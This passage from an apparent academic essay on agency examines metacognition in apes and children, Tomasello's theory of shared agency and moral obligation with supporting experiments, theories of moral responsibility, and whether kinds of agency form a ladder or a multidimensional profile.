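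Tomasello has particular reason to be careful about that question, because he argues in the same review that great apes don't understand beliefs. In his view, understanding a belief means grasping that someone's perspective may differ from reality, and apes have consistently failed tests that require them to act on another's false belief. Yet he also says that apes monitor and adjust their own beliefs. Both claims can be true only if an ape can check a belief without grasping that it is a belief, which puts his position closer to procedural metacognition than he suggests in his reply.

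Three-year-olds raise a similar problem. Those in the puppet experiment did no better than chance when experimenters asked them directly about false beliefs. Helming and colleagues infer that the children implicitly understood that their own beliefs could be wrong, even though they could not yet answer questions about it. One could equally infer that rechecking takes less understanding than the researchers suppose.

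Proust (2019) warns against settling the matter by definition, for instance by defining metacognition as a thought about another thought. Judging by the window experiment, apes retain the effect of an earlier view when a new one contradicts it, and they seek information that would resolve the conflict. This goes beyond choosing between imagined options. It could be interpreted as apes reflecting on their beliefs as beliefs, but a more modest interpretation fits the behaviour nearly as well.

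### Reflecting on desires

Apes and children in these experiments check whether they are right about where the reward is, but they don't ask whether to want it. Frankfurt holds that even a spider guides its own movements when it walks, but that the ability to ask whether to want something distinguishes persons from other agents.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. He was most interested in the second-order desire that a particular first-order desire should move one to act. He contrasted this with the case of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take it.

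Frankfurt then compared two addicts. One wants the drug but also wants to give it up, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than himself has moved him. The other addict may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt called such a being a wanton, and thought that very young children and all nonhuman animals were wantons.

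Frankfurt allowed that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what he wants. So a chimpanzee could pass every test of belief revision and still be a wanton, because it could check how to get food without checking its desire for food. Tomasello's metacognitive tier and Frankfurt's second-order desires both involve one level of control acting on another, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

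The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), applied the idea of reflection to both beliefs and desires. Seeing something gives a person an impulse to believe it, and wanting something gives her an impulse to pursue it. Because human beings can turn their attention to these impulses, they can step back and ask whether to follow them. Korsgaard thought that other animals can't do this, and that their perceptions and desires therefore lead directly to belief and action. Once a person has stepped back, the impulse alone is no longer enough, and she needs a reason to believe or act.

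The window experiment need not count against Korsgaard, even though the apes seem to step back from what they have just seen. An agent that looks again might be asking whether the bigger reward is really on the left, and this question about the boxes is enough to explain what the apes did. Korsgaard's reflective distance involves a question about the agent's own grounds, namely whether what it saw is a good reason to believe that the reward is there.

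### Reasons without reflection

Apes may act for reasons even if they never ask whether those reasons are good. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that animals can act for reasons without full conceptual abilities. She defines these as the abilities to take a piece of information apart, recombine its elements freely and use them in reasoning far removed from the creature's immediate needs. She thinks they seem necessary only when philosophers focus on reasons for belief and neglect reasons for action. An animal can have reasons for action that apply only in certain contexts, so it can be rational in some situations without being rational in all of them.

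Hurley counts useful behaviour as acting for a reason only if the animal's aims and perceptions combine flexibly, so that it can pursue the same aim by different means and act differently on the same perception when its aims change. It must also make sense to say that the animal has made a mistake, and the animal must be able to try again.

Conditioned responses fail this test. A rat that has learned to associate a place with food will keep approaching the place even if the experimenter withholds food whenever it does so, which means it isn't approaching in order to get food. Yet the rat approaches less if it has learned to associate the food with nausea. It can therefore respond to the value of an outcome without responding to the connection between its action and the outcome, so Hurley treats flexibility as having several kinds and degrees.

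An experiment with chimpanzees may illustrate a reason bound to a context. Sally Boysen and Gary Berntson (1995) let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes of sweets, and then gave that dish to another chimpanzee. The first chimpanzee had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one, and it persistently failed to. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, the animals usually pointed to the smaller number. They could treat getting more sweets as a reason to point to the smaller amount, but only when the sweets were out of sight.

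Hurley's picture of islands may also fit reflection. Three-year-olds looked again when a partner disagreed with them, but not when the views through two windows conflicted. If a single metacognitive tier supervised all their decisions, we would expect it to respond to both kinds of conflict. Tomasello explains the difference by saying that young children find other people's perspectives especially striking. If so, we can't tell when a child will use her metacognitive tier just from knowing that she has one.

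### Kornblith's objection

Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers expect far too much of reflection. The usual reason for demanding it is that our unreflective beliefs and impulses may be mistaken, so we ought to examine them before we rely on them. Kornblith replies that reflection is a psychological process that may be mistaken too. If the possibility of error means that we must check a process before relying on it, we must also check our reflection, then check that check, and so on without end. If we may stop and rely on a process we haven't checked, we need a further reason not to rely on our first impressions.

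There is good evidence that reflection can fail to reveal why we made a choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Participants favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

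The objection applies to Frankfurt as well. If a first-order desire counts as a person's own only when she endorses it, it seems she must also endorse the endorsement. Frankfurt answered in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), by comparing her to someone checking a sum, who can always add the figures again but may reasonably stop when she is satisfied that further checking wouldn't change the result.

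An agent can have good reason to check a decision once and no reason to check it again, even though it might still be wrong. This is partly because each check can reduce its reward. Suppose now that each extra look deducts 1 from the reward, and that a second look is right only 95 per cent of the time. An ape with a confidence of 0.5 should still take the second look, since it can then expect 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, compared with 5 if it doesn't look. A third look that raised the accuracy to 98 per cent would add only 0.3 to the expected reward before the further deduction of 1, so the ape should stop after the second.

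This stops the regress, but it concedes a good deal to Kornblith. The agent stops checking because some process it hasn't examined, perhaps a feeling, leaves it satisfied, so reflection can't be what makes a decision trustworthy in the first place. Korsgaard could reply that her argument doesn't depend on reliability, because a person who has asked herself whether to act on an impulse has to answer, even if she learns that her impulses are usually reliable. That seems right about people who have asked the question, but it gives us no reason to deny that those who haven't, such as someone opening a window in a stuffy room, are acting for reasons.

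A check is also less useful if it is likely to repeat the original error. In the window experiment, an ape that looked through the same lens again would have seen the same misleading view, whereas a look from above could correct it. People who search their own minds for the reasons behind a choice may likewise repeat their original mistake. A partner who has looked from the other side of the table is less likely to share it. So a three-year-old who looks again because a playmate disagrees is using a good method, even if she can't yet say what a belief is.

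## Moral control: answering to other people and to norms

Other people help us check our beliefs, and they also check our actions. The cyclist on the pavement has to answer to the person she knocked over, and she may reproach herself before anyone else does. Tomasello traces this kind of control back to pairs of individuals pursuing one goal. He divides what he calls shared agency into joint agency with a partner and collective agency with a cultural group.

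### How two partners make a "we"

Suppose two children want a box of sweets that slides towards them only if they pull two ropes at the same time. They first form a joint goal, which means that each child wants the two of them to get the box and knows that the other wants this too. A child who only wanted sweets for herself could stop once she had some, but the joint goal isn't met until both children have theirs.

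Next they take roles, one at each rope. They could swap places, and whoever holds a rope has to pull when her partner pulls. Tomasello (2020, *The moral psychology of obligation*) thinks young children first come to see a partner as an equal this way, because the standard for a role applies to anyone who takes it.

Then one says "Let's do it together" and the other says "OK". This commits them both and gives each the standing to complain if the other gives up.

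From then on they regulate each other. If one child drops her rope, the other may tell her that she has to pull. The first child usually accepts the complaint because it appeals to an agreement she helped make. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* explains that the feedback loop found inside a single ape runs between two people in this case. The agreed standard is the reference value, either partner can notice a shortfall, and a protest is the correction. A child who feels guilty about letting go of the rope is using the same loop to regulate herself.

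She might also pick up the rope only because she is afraid of losing a useful partner, which Tomasello doesn't count as obligation. Someone who worries about what "they" will think of her is managing her reputation, and the emotion that goes with this is shame, whereas feeling guilty involves accepting the standard she has fallen short of. He likewise argues that trading favours can't be the source of obligation, since I may return a favour out of gratitude without thinking that you had a claim on me.

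In his evolutionary account, our ancestors reached a point where they had to find food together or starve. Individuals chose good partners and avoided bad ones, but they also protested, giving a bad partner the chance to improve before they dropped him. *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, the commentary that questioned chimpanzees as a model of our ancestors, objects that this is close to circular, because it explains human cooperation by a pressure to cooperate. The account avoids the circularity if some outside change, such as a shortage of small game, came first. But then we need to know why the ancestors of the other apes escaped that change or responded to it differently.

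### Experiments with partners

The stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory, is a good test of whether two individuals can commit to a joint goal. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone. Together they can catch a stag, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If a hare is worth h, a share of the stag is worth s, and a hunter thinks that her partner will come with probability p, she should go for the stag when

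ps > h

If a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 2, she needs a confidence of only 0.2 that her partner will hunt the stag too. If the hare is worth 8, she needs 0.8. Her partner faces the same decision, so her confidence depends partly on how confident he is in her, and a shout of "Stag!" can raise both.

In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) gave this problem to pairs of chimpanzees and pairs of four-year-olds. When the hare was worth little and the partners could easily see what each other was doing, both species coordinated on the stag more than 90 per cent of the time. When the hare was worth more and the partner was harder to observe, the chimpanzees became less successful, but the children stayed highly successful because they communicated more often and more specifically.

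Tomasello concludes that chimpanzees don't perceive a dilemma and just go for the stag, hoping their partner will follow. But two partners who always went for the stag would succeed every time, whatever the hare was worth. The drop in success suggests that some chimpanzees hesitated, or waited for their partner to move first, which works only if they can see the partner. The experiment is good evidence that children solve the dilemma by talking and gesturing, but weaker evidence that chimpanzees don't notice the dilemma.

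A child may agree on a goal without feeling bound by it. Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) studied what happens when someone leaves a game. In one experiment, an adult either agreed with a child to play together or joined in uninvited, and then stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, more often if there had been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference. In another experiment, someone lured the children away to a different game. Both the 30 three-year-olds and the 30 four-year-olds were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by looking at the adult or handing her the toy, if they had agreed to play together.

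In his 2020 article, Tomasello calls leave-taking perhaps the strongest evidence that young children understand commitments as binding. He also says that children never took leave without a commitment, but the published result was only that they did so less often. A sceptic could say that children have learned that an adult who has asked them to play will mind if they walk off. That would explain why children glance at the adult when leaving, but it fits less well with their own complaints. Three-year-olds protested when a partner neglected his part in a joint commitment, but not when he didn't know what to do. They tended to say how one must play the part rather than that they disliked what he had done.

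Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) also tested sharing in pairs of three-year-olds. The two children pulled in a board together, after which one had three rewards and the other had one. According to Tomasello, the child with three gave her partner one, making the shares equal, about three-quarters of the time. Children shared much less equally when the rewards were a windfall, or when each child had worked separately for her own, so effort alone doesn't explain the result. Chimpanzees in a similar task let a partner take food just as often when the two hadn't worked together as when they had.

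Tomasello argues that greater fondness between children who work together does not explain why they share equally. A child moved by affection might give her partner more than half, but these children gave only enough to make the shares equal. In a related experiment, children who had collaborated were reluctant to accept a division that favoured either side, including their own.

### Whether acting together creates an obligation

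Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of larger plans, also has an account of shared action. In his account, a child can intend that she and an adult play ball, and work out that she should therefore throw the ball back, without thinking that she owes the adult a throw. The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds instead that people who act together are jointly committed, and that a joint commitment by its nature includes obligations to one another.

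In his reply to commentators, Tomasello reports a dilemma that the philosopher Philip Pettit put to him. If he starts from Bratman's kind of shared action, he seems to leave the origin of obligation unexplained, but if he starts from Gilbert's, he has already assumed the obligation he set out to explain.

Tomasello answers that commitment comes in degrees. He describes a version of the stag hunt in which an adult and a child were collecting small rewards when a large one appeared that they could get only by working together. The adult said nothing, but looked excitedly from the child to the reward. Children went after the large reward, and often scolded the adult if she then slacked off. In other experiments, an explicit agreement created a stronger sense of obligation than an implicit one. Similarly, someone who promises to come to a party with thirty guests is less obliged to come than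 someone whose host is counting on him.

This shows that obligations can be weak or strong, but not how the weakest one arises, just as ranking debts by size doesn't explain why anyone owes anything. Tomasello therefore also relies on the ideas that partners see each other as equally deserving and that people care about being good members of a "we". These ideas make it easier to understand why a child would come to feel obliged. They don't settle whether she really is obliged, and he accepts that no psychological explanation can tell us what we ought to do.

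### From a partner to anyone in the group

Unlike a promise between two playmates, many norms bind strangers, and nobody now alive agreed to them. Tomasello thinks that human groups grew, from about 150,000 years ago, until many of their members didn't know one another. Members had to recognise who belonged and rely on one another to do things in the expected way. He treats such a group as one large collaboration, with membership as the basic role. A member who corrects a stranger speaks for the group, and the correction applies to anyone who did the same thing. In his view, children accept norms they had no part in making because they come to see themselves as members, and so almost as co-authors.

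Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether young children treat a rule as binding on a third party. An experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movements in a context where they broke no rule. Children of both ages objected, or tried to teach the puppet, more often when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The children can't simply have disliked the movements, which were the same in both conditions, and they had nothing to gain from stopping the puppet.

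By age five, children can create norms as well as enforce them. Tomasello describes small groups that invented rules for a new game with no adult in charge, then taught newcomers that they had to play it that way. In another experiment, children protested when somebody who had agreed to a rule broke it, but not when somebody who hadn't agreed to it did.

Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, doubt that three-year-olds think of rules as belonging to a group. A girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato may take this to be the right way to prepare potatoes, without knowing that other people do it differently. The groups in experiments also have obvious markers, such as matching T-shirts, that real groups often lack. Moll and colleagues cite an experiment in which children raced to fill a stick with beads. Those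 under four or five didn't understand that they could win by taking beads their opponent needed. This is awkward for Tomasello, who connects group-mindedness with competition between early human groups.

Some evidence supports him. In one experiment, preschool children enforced a convention on members of their own group but not on outsiders, which they would hardly have done if they thought it applied to everyone. Still, the children had learned about the groups from the experimenters. Young children seem able to connect a rule with a group when somebody points out the group, but it is less clear that they usually do.

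### Comparisons with apes and between cultures

Tomasello's claim that shared agency is uniquely human depends on apes failing where children succeed, but some of those failures were observed in very few animals. In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello had an adult stop in the middle of a shared activity. Every child aged between 18 and 24 months tried at least once to bring the adult back in, and no chimpanzee did. But there were only three chimpanzees, all young, and their partner was a human. In experiments published in 1937, Meredith Crawford had pairs of chimpanzees pull in a heavy box together, and some of them did gesture to a partner who had stopped pulling.

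Moll and colleagues add that experimenters have usually compared children with juvenile or adult apes, so differences between species are mixed up with differences in age. Children and apes may also understand the same task differently. *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking* discusses a task in which participants must pour water into a narrow tube to make a peanut float up. Some apes manage it, but most children under six don't. Children tended to ask the adult for advice, and some worried about spilling the water. Only 8 per cent of four-year-olds succeeded alone, but 67 per cent succeeded after an adult gave them teaching cues. Nobody would conclude from this that apes understand water better than children do, so we should be equally careful about inferring that children understand more when they outperform apes.

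Other researchers have observed apes acting against free-riders. Suchak and colleagues (2016) let a group of eleven chimpanzees choose their own partners for a task that needed two or three of them to pull together. The chimpanzees cooperated more than 3,500 times, at least five times as often as they competed. They avoided or protested against others who stole rewards, and dominant animals sometimes intervened against thieves who had taken nothing from them. Samuni and colleagues (2018) found that wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast were more likely to get meat if they had taken part in the hunt, regardless of how much they begged. This finding contradicts the claim, as emptywheel reports it, that chimpanzees don't distinguish hunters from free-riders.

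The evidence is mixed, however. Riedl and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees a way to take stolen food away from a thief. Dominant animals used it when the food had been theirs, but not when it had been stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative. A dominant animal that breaks up a theft in its own group may be keeping order or protecting its access to food.

Tomasello also points out that human hunter-gatherers lend one another weapons and carry one another's children on a hunt, and that nobody has reported chimpanzees helping one another in this way. The field studies count against his broadest statements about apes, but they don't yet show a thief accepting that it deserved its treatment. His account of obligation requires that acceptance.

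Tomasello's evidence about children comes mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and he concedes that his account can't count as universal while this is so. He expects children everywhere to be alike until about three and to diverge later, as they learn local norms. He says that earlier cultural differences would cast doubt on his account. Few data exist on whether there are such differences, partly because toddlers in many small societies are shy of adult strangers.

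Tomasello attributes the change at age three largely to maturation. Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2021), in *How to create a cultural species*, contrast him with the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks children learn skills such as reading other people's minds from their culture, much as they learn to read print. If she is right, the age at which children begin to share agency might vary with how adults treat them.

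The best cross-cultural evidence concerns older children. Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, then let each child watch a peer who seemed to be playing it wrongly. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the peer seemed to break the rules than when the peer followed them, but how often and how they intervened varied between societies. So enforcing a convention seems to be widespread by school age, though we still don't know whether it begins at three everywhere.

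### Norms as an extension of instrumental control

Humans may differ from apes here in degree. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) proposes in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* that human norms grew out of a much older ability to control action by its expected outcome. An ape that must climb a tree to get a fruit is already under a kind of pressure, since it will fail by its own standard if it doesn't climb. Tomasello also starts from this instrumental pressure. When partners need each other, "I must climb to get the fruit" can become "I must hold the branch, or we won't get the fruit".

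Gonzalez-Cabrera thinks that instrumental reasoning and shared agency then shaped each other over evolutionary time. He describes the result with three scales:

- Generality is the range of people to whom an individual takes the norm to apply.
- Intrinsic motivation is how far the individual follows the norm for its own sake, rather than for a reward or from fear of punishment.
- Corrective attitude is how strongly the individual is inclined to correct or punish those who break it, including itself.

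A female chimpanzee that joins a new group may adopt its way of cracking nuts. If this is a norm, it is a narrow one, and she may just be copying influential animals. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, only men who have become *epeme* by killing big game are allowed to eat certain cuts of meat. This norm also applies to few people, but the Hadza take breaches of it seriously, and some hunters might obey it from conviction and others only from fear of illness.

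The scales help because they separate questions that the word "norm" conflates. A chimpanzee could correct others without caring about a rule for its own sake, or care about a practice that it never enforces. But the scales leave open why some obligations remain when the goal is gone, while instrumental pressure disappears. An ape that no longer wants the fruit has no reason to climb, but a child who no longer wants to play still owes her partner an explanation.

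### Holding people responsible

We blame the cyclist, not her bicycle, and we would probably not blame a two-year-old who rode a tricycle into somebody's legs. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson began from such reactions in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. We feel indignation when we see others treated badly, and guilt when we have behaved badly ourselves.

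Strawson distinguished two ways in which resentment can be misplaced. In the first, a lorry forced the cyclist off the road, or she couldn't have seen the pedestrian. She is still someone we can blame, but her swerve didn't express ill will. In the second, the rider turns out to be a small child or severely deranged. We then stop expecting the usual regard from that person and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we try to manage, treat or train them. He thought parents move between this attitude and the ordinary one, because young children are only gradually becoming capable of resentment and of deserving it.

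Tomasello draws on this tradition, particularly the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that people can have moral obligations only if they can make demands on others and on themselves. Moll and colleagues object that infants relate to others as a "you" long before the age of three. Babies of two or three months smile and coo at people, and become upset if an adult looks back with a blank face. But Moll and colleagues agree that a one-year-old who pulls her mother's hair doesn't feel guilty or apologise. A baby can want a response from somebody without yet being able to hold anyone to account, so much of this dispute is about what "second person" means.

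An account based on our reactions has to explain when they are fair. Two-year-olds would not become responsible just because a village habitually resented them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to describe the capacities that make such reactions appropriate. They focused on the mechanism that actually produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, because of a kind of example due to Frankfurt. A man votes for a candidate after thinking it over, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him vote that way if he had leaned towards the other candidate. He couldn't have voted otherwise, yet he seems responsible because the device played no part in his vote.

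Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. The mechanism must be receptive, which means that it recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. Somebody who thinks that a £100 fare is a good reason to stay at home, but that a £200 fare is not, shows no such pattern. The mechanism must also be reactive, which means that a sufficient reason to do otherwise can lead the person to do otherwise. This requirement is much weaker. The mechanism need only react to one such reason in some possible situation, because they think this shows that it could react to any.

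Mele gives a good counterexample. A man with agoraphobia hasn't left his house for ten years and wouldn't go next door for his daughter's wedding, but he would run out if the house were on fire. It sounds wrong to say that this makes him responsible for missing the wedding. The case suggests that the degree of reactivity matters, just as the degree of receptivity does.

Ownership means that the person has taken responsibility for the mechanism. She sees her choices as having effects in the world, accepts that others may fairly resent or thank her for them, and bases this view of herself on evidence. Most people come to see themselves this way through their upbringing, as their parents praise and blame them.

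A four-year-old who tells the puppet that it is playing the game wrongly recognises the rule as a reason. Her recognition follows a sensible pattern, since children excuse a partner who doesn't know what to do. But her protest concerns the puppet's behaviour, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to the mechanism behind her own. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) found a large gap between the norm children endorsed and how they acted. Children from three to eight said that they themselves should share stickers equally, but they didn't do so until seven or eight. The younger ones correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves.

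Such children are receptive to a norm of fairness but only weakly reactive to it. They still meet Fischer and Ravizza's lenient standard, because three-year-olds sometimes turn down a bribe to abandon a partner. Ownership is probably the larger obstacle. Three-year-olds who have accidentally spoiled a playmate's work make an effort to repair it, which suggests that they already see themselves as answerable for some harms. Seeing oneself as answerable in general requires much more. We can reasonably ask a four-year-old to apologise for breaking a promise to a friend, but we cannot reasonably hold her responsible for the damage a rumour does to a stranger. As Moll and colleagues describe his view, Tomasello does not call children responsible agents until they are six or seven.

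### Moral motives without answerability

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues for a category between moral agents and moral patients, which he calls moral subjects. A moral subject sometimes acts for moral reasons but isn't responsible for doing so. One of his examples is Grace, an elephant in Kenya who came upon the dying matriarch of another family, used her tusks to lift the matriarch to her feet, and stayed with her after she fell again.

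Rowlands thinks an emotion can be moral if it reliably responds to something that really is good or bad, such as another creature's suffering, even if the animal has no concept of good or bad. He doesn't suppose that Grace thought she ought to help. A common objection is that an animal that can't examine its motives has no control over them, so they can't count as its reasons. Rowlands replies, much as Kornblith does about belief, that a person could equally lack control over her reflections, so examining her motives doesn't by itself give her control.

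The reply seems right, but it is hard to know which animals have such emotions. In an experiment that Masserman, Wechkin and Terris published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. One stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve. They may have felt sympathy or wanted to avoid an unpleasant sight and sound. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving a monkey a shutter that hides the other animal without stopping the shocks. A sympathetic monkey should still be reluctant to pull the chain when the shutter is closed.

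Psychopaths can plan, reflect and argue, yet they show little guilt or concern for others. Whether they are fully responsible depends partly on what they understand. James Blair (1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think that a teacher's permission would make the talking acceptable but not the hitting. The psychopaths did not make this distinction. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued from evidence of this kind that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge that blame requires.

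Blair's participants had treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the authorities said, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression. To remove that incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners how many acts on a list most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, then asked the prisoners to pick out those acts. A man's overall psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did.

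This weakens the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but it doesn't settle whether they are receptive to moral reasons. A colour-blind man can learn which fruits other people call red without seeing the colour himself. Similarly, a psychopath may know which acts others condemn without recognising any moral reason against them. Matthew Talbert argues that we may still blame him, because treating another person's pain as unimportant expresses the contempt that we respond to with resentment. Fischer and Ravizza would excuse a psychopath who can't recognise moral reasons at all, but not one who recognises them and doesn't care. Psychopathy comes in degrees, so both kinds of people may be diagnosed with it.

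### When the rule itself is unjust

A child could enforce an unfair rule as readily as a fair one. Suppose that in a game, children in green T-shirts always get one turn and those in blue get two. A girl who stops a child in green from taking a second turn understands the rule and applies it to a third party, perhaps against her own wishes. She would also need a standard for judging the rule to see that it is unjust.

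In *The Moral Psychology of Obligation by Michael Tomasello*, a commentary criticising Tomasello's article, Killen and Dahl (2020) argue that moral judgments don't depend on what one's group thinks and that they apply to members of other groups too. They think that children learn morality by resisting others and coming into conflict with them, as well as by cooperating.

Tomasello agrees wholeheartedly. A group's norms often conflict or fail to fit the case, and each member has to decide for herself and take responsibility for the decision. Someone who neglects a duty in order to save her drowning child can justify this by appealing to a value that the whole group shares. He also describes five-year-olds who saw three other children being callous to a child in need. Many of the five-year-olds helped the child instead of following the others.

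Much moral criticism opposes one of a group's norms by appealing to another that the group already accepts. For example, a reformer can say that we claim to give equal shares for equal work but give girls half. Gonzalez-Cabrera similarly distinguishes between the norm a group follows and the norm an individual thinks the group should follow, and a person can be mistaken about either.

The explanation works less well for victims outside the group. Tomasello reports that preschool children who see someone harm a member of their own group protest whether the offender is an insider or an outsider. This shows that they think anyone can do wrong, but the victims in these cases were always members of their own group. In other experiments, children of three and four thought it less bad for members of an invented group to harm outsiders than to harm one another. Tomasello holds that we can feel sympathy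 for those outside our moral community but have obligations only within it, and that some people come to include all of humanity in theirs. He can describe that change, but to call it an improvement, we need a reason why outsiders deserved to be included all along. Belonging to the "we" can't be that reason, because they didn't yet belong to it.

Some evidence suggests that children can judge a rule as well as enforce it. Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) gave 32 groups of three five-year-olds a set of unequal rewards and a wheel of fortune to divide them. In half the groups, the wheel gave each child the same chance, and the children mostly accepted the result even when they did badly. The other groups had a biased wheel and often decided to change the rules. But in each of these groups, a child who stood to lose from the bias was there to object. A harder test would be a wheel that favoured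 all three children at the expense of a fourth who wasn't in the room.

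## Ladder, profile or separate concepts: how the kinds of agency relate

A five-year-old who objects to a biased wheel of fortune can steer her hand, choose whether to speak up, reconsider if a friend disagrees, and hold the others to a standard of fairness. Everything else seems to fall on a line between her and a bacterium, which can only steer, and five familiar cases fit this order well.

| | Corrects towards a target | Has goals of its own | Chooses between imagined options | Checks its own decisions | Answers to others for its acts |
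|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, if self-maintenance is enough | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
| Lizard | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No sign of it | No |
| Toddler (20 months) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Senses uncertainty | Hardly |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row of the table includes everything in the row above it, and usually more. This may be because of how agency is structured, or only because of which cases and capacities we chose.

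### A ladder

Some capacities clearly presuppose others. Nobody can reconsider a decision without having made one, and choosing between two routes is of little use if you can't follow either. Another argument for a ladder is that evolution can add a new level of control without rebuilding the old one. An animal that can already chase a fly, for example, needs only an extra mechanism that starts and stops the chase. Tomasello's tiers fit this pattern, since each regulates the one below.

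The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a different ladder in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He distinguished four kinds of creature by how they arrive at good behaviour. Suppose they all come across a poisonous berry:

- A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour. Some are born avoiding the berry and some are not, and natural selection removes those that eat it.
- A Skinnerian creature (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) tries things out and repeats what went well. It eats a berry, feels ill and avoids them afterwards, provided the first one didn't kill it.
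- A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper) first tries the action out in an inner model of the world. It foresees the illness and leaves the berry alone.
- A Gregorian creature (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) also thinks with tools that others have made, above all words. It can ask a neighbour about the berry.

Each kind keeps the abilities of the earlier ones, so a person who owns a field guide can still learn from a bad meal. But Dennett's rungs don't match Tomasello's. Dennett thought reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates were Popperian to some extent, because they use what they know to rule out some actions before trying them, whereas Tomasello thinks lizards can't compare imagined options. Dennett also has no separate rung for checking one's own decisions. The two ladders differ partly because Dennett asks how a creature finds a good move, while Tomasello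 asks how much control it has over its choice.

Barandiaran's (2025) ladder in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* starts much lower than Tomasello's, with self-maintaining protocells, the presumed forerunners of living cells, and rises to human autonomy. He points out that a whisper carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people travelling, whereas pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. The travellers supply the energy themselves because of what the whisper means to them. Slightly longer days similarly prompt birds to migrate, so the contrast between pushing and prompting appears well before human reasoning.

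The philosopher Matthew Boyle has questioned whether adding a higher rung to the ladder leaves the lower ones unchanged. In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), he criticised the idea that human beings have an animal's perceptions and desires with a capacity for reflection added on top. A woman who is hungry at six o'clock may want the dinner she has promised to cook for friends at eight, and no lizard is hungry in that way. If Boyle is right, we can't assume that steering is the same in an adult as in a lizard. But reflection could still depend on some form of steering, which is enough for the two to be rungs on a ladder.

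The view that the kinds of agency form a strict ladder is testable because it rules out most combinations of capacities. Suppose a creature either has or lacks each of four capacities: steering, choosing, checking and answering to others. There are 16 possible combinations if the capacities are independent, but only five, from none of the four to all of them, if each capacity requires the one before it.

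### Profiles

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, doubt that a single scale can rank the more developed kinds of agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, treat each agent as a point in a space with several dimensions. They call its position an agential profile and begin with seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
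2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: combining these two capacities to estimate the value of possible actions.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
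7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton's natural example of a low profile is the larva of a sponge. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Their mechanical example is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room by wandering around it, checks the floor from time to time and switches itself on when there is enough dust. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it would not be guided by anything it had detected.

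The robot has a learned map, which the larva presumably lacks, but the robot depends on people to empty and mend it. The question of which is more of an agent may have no answer beyond a list of such differences. The differences are facts, and an experimenter could test, for example, whether the robot takes a better route after someone moves the sofa.

The seven capacities are less independent than a seven-dimensional space suggests. By definition, expectation requires representation and goals, and learning requires expectation. Autonomy concerns how the system exercises the other six. Some of the capacities therefore form a small ladder within the profile, and Chai and Railton stress that the capacities work together. Their degrees can still vary separately, so one animal may learn quickly but plan badly, and another may do the opposite.

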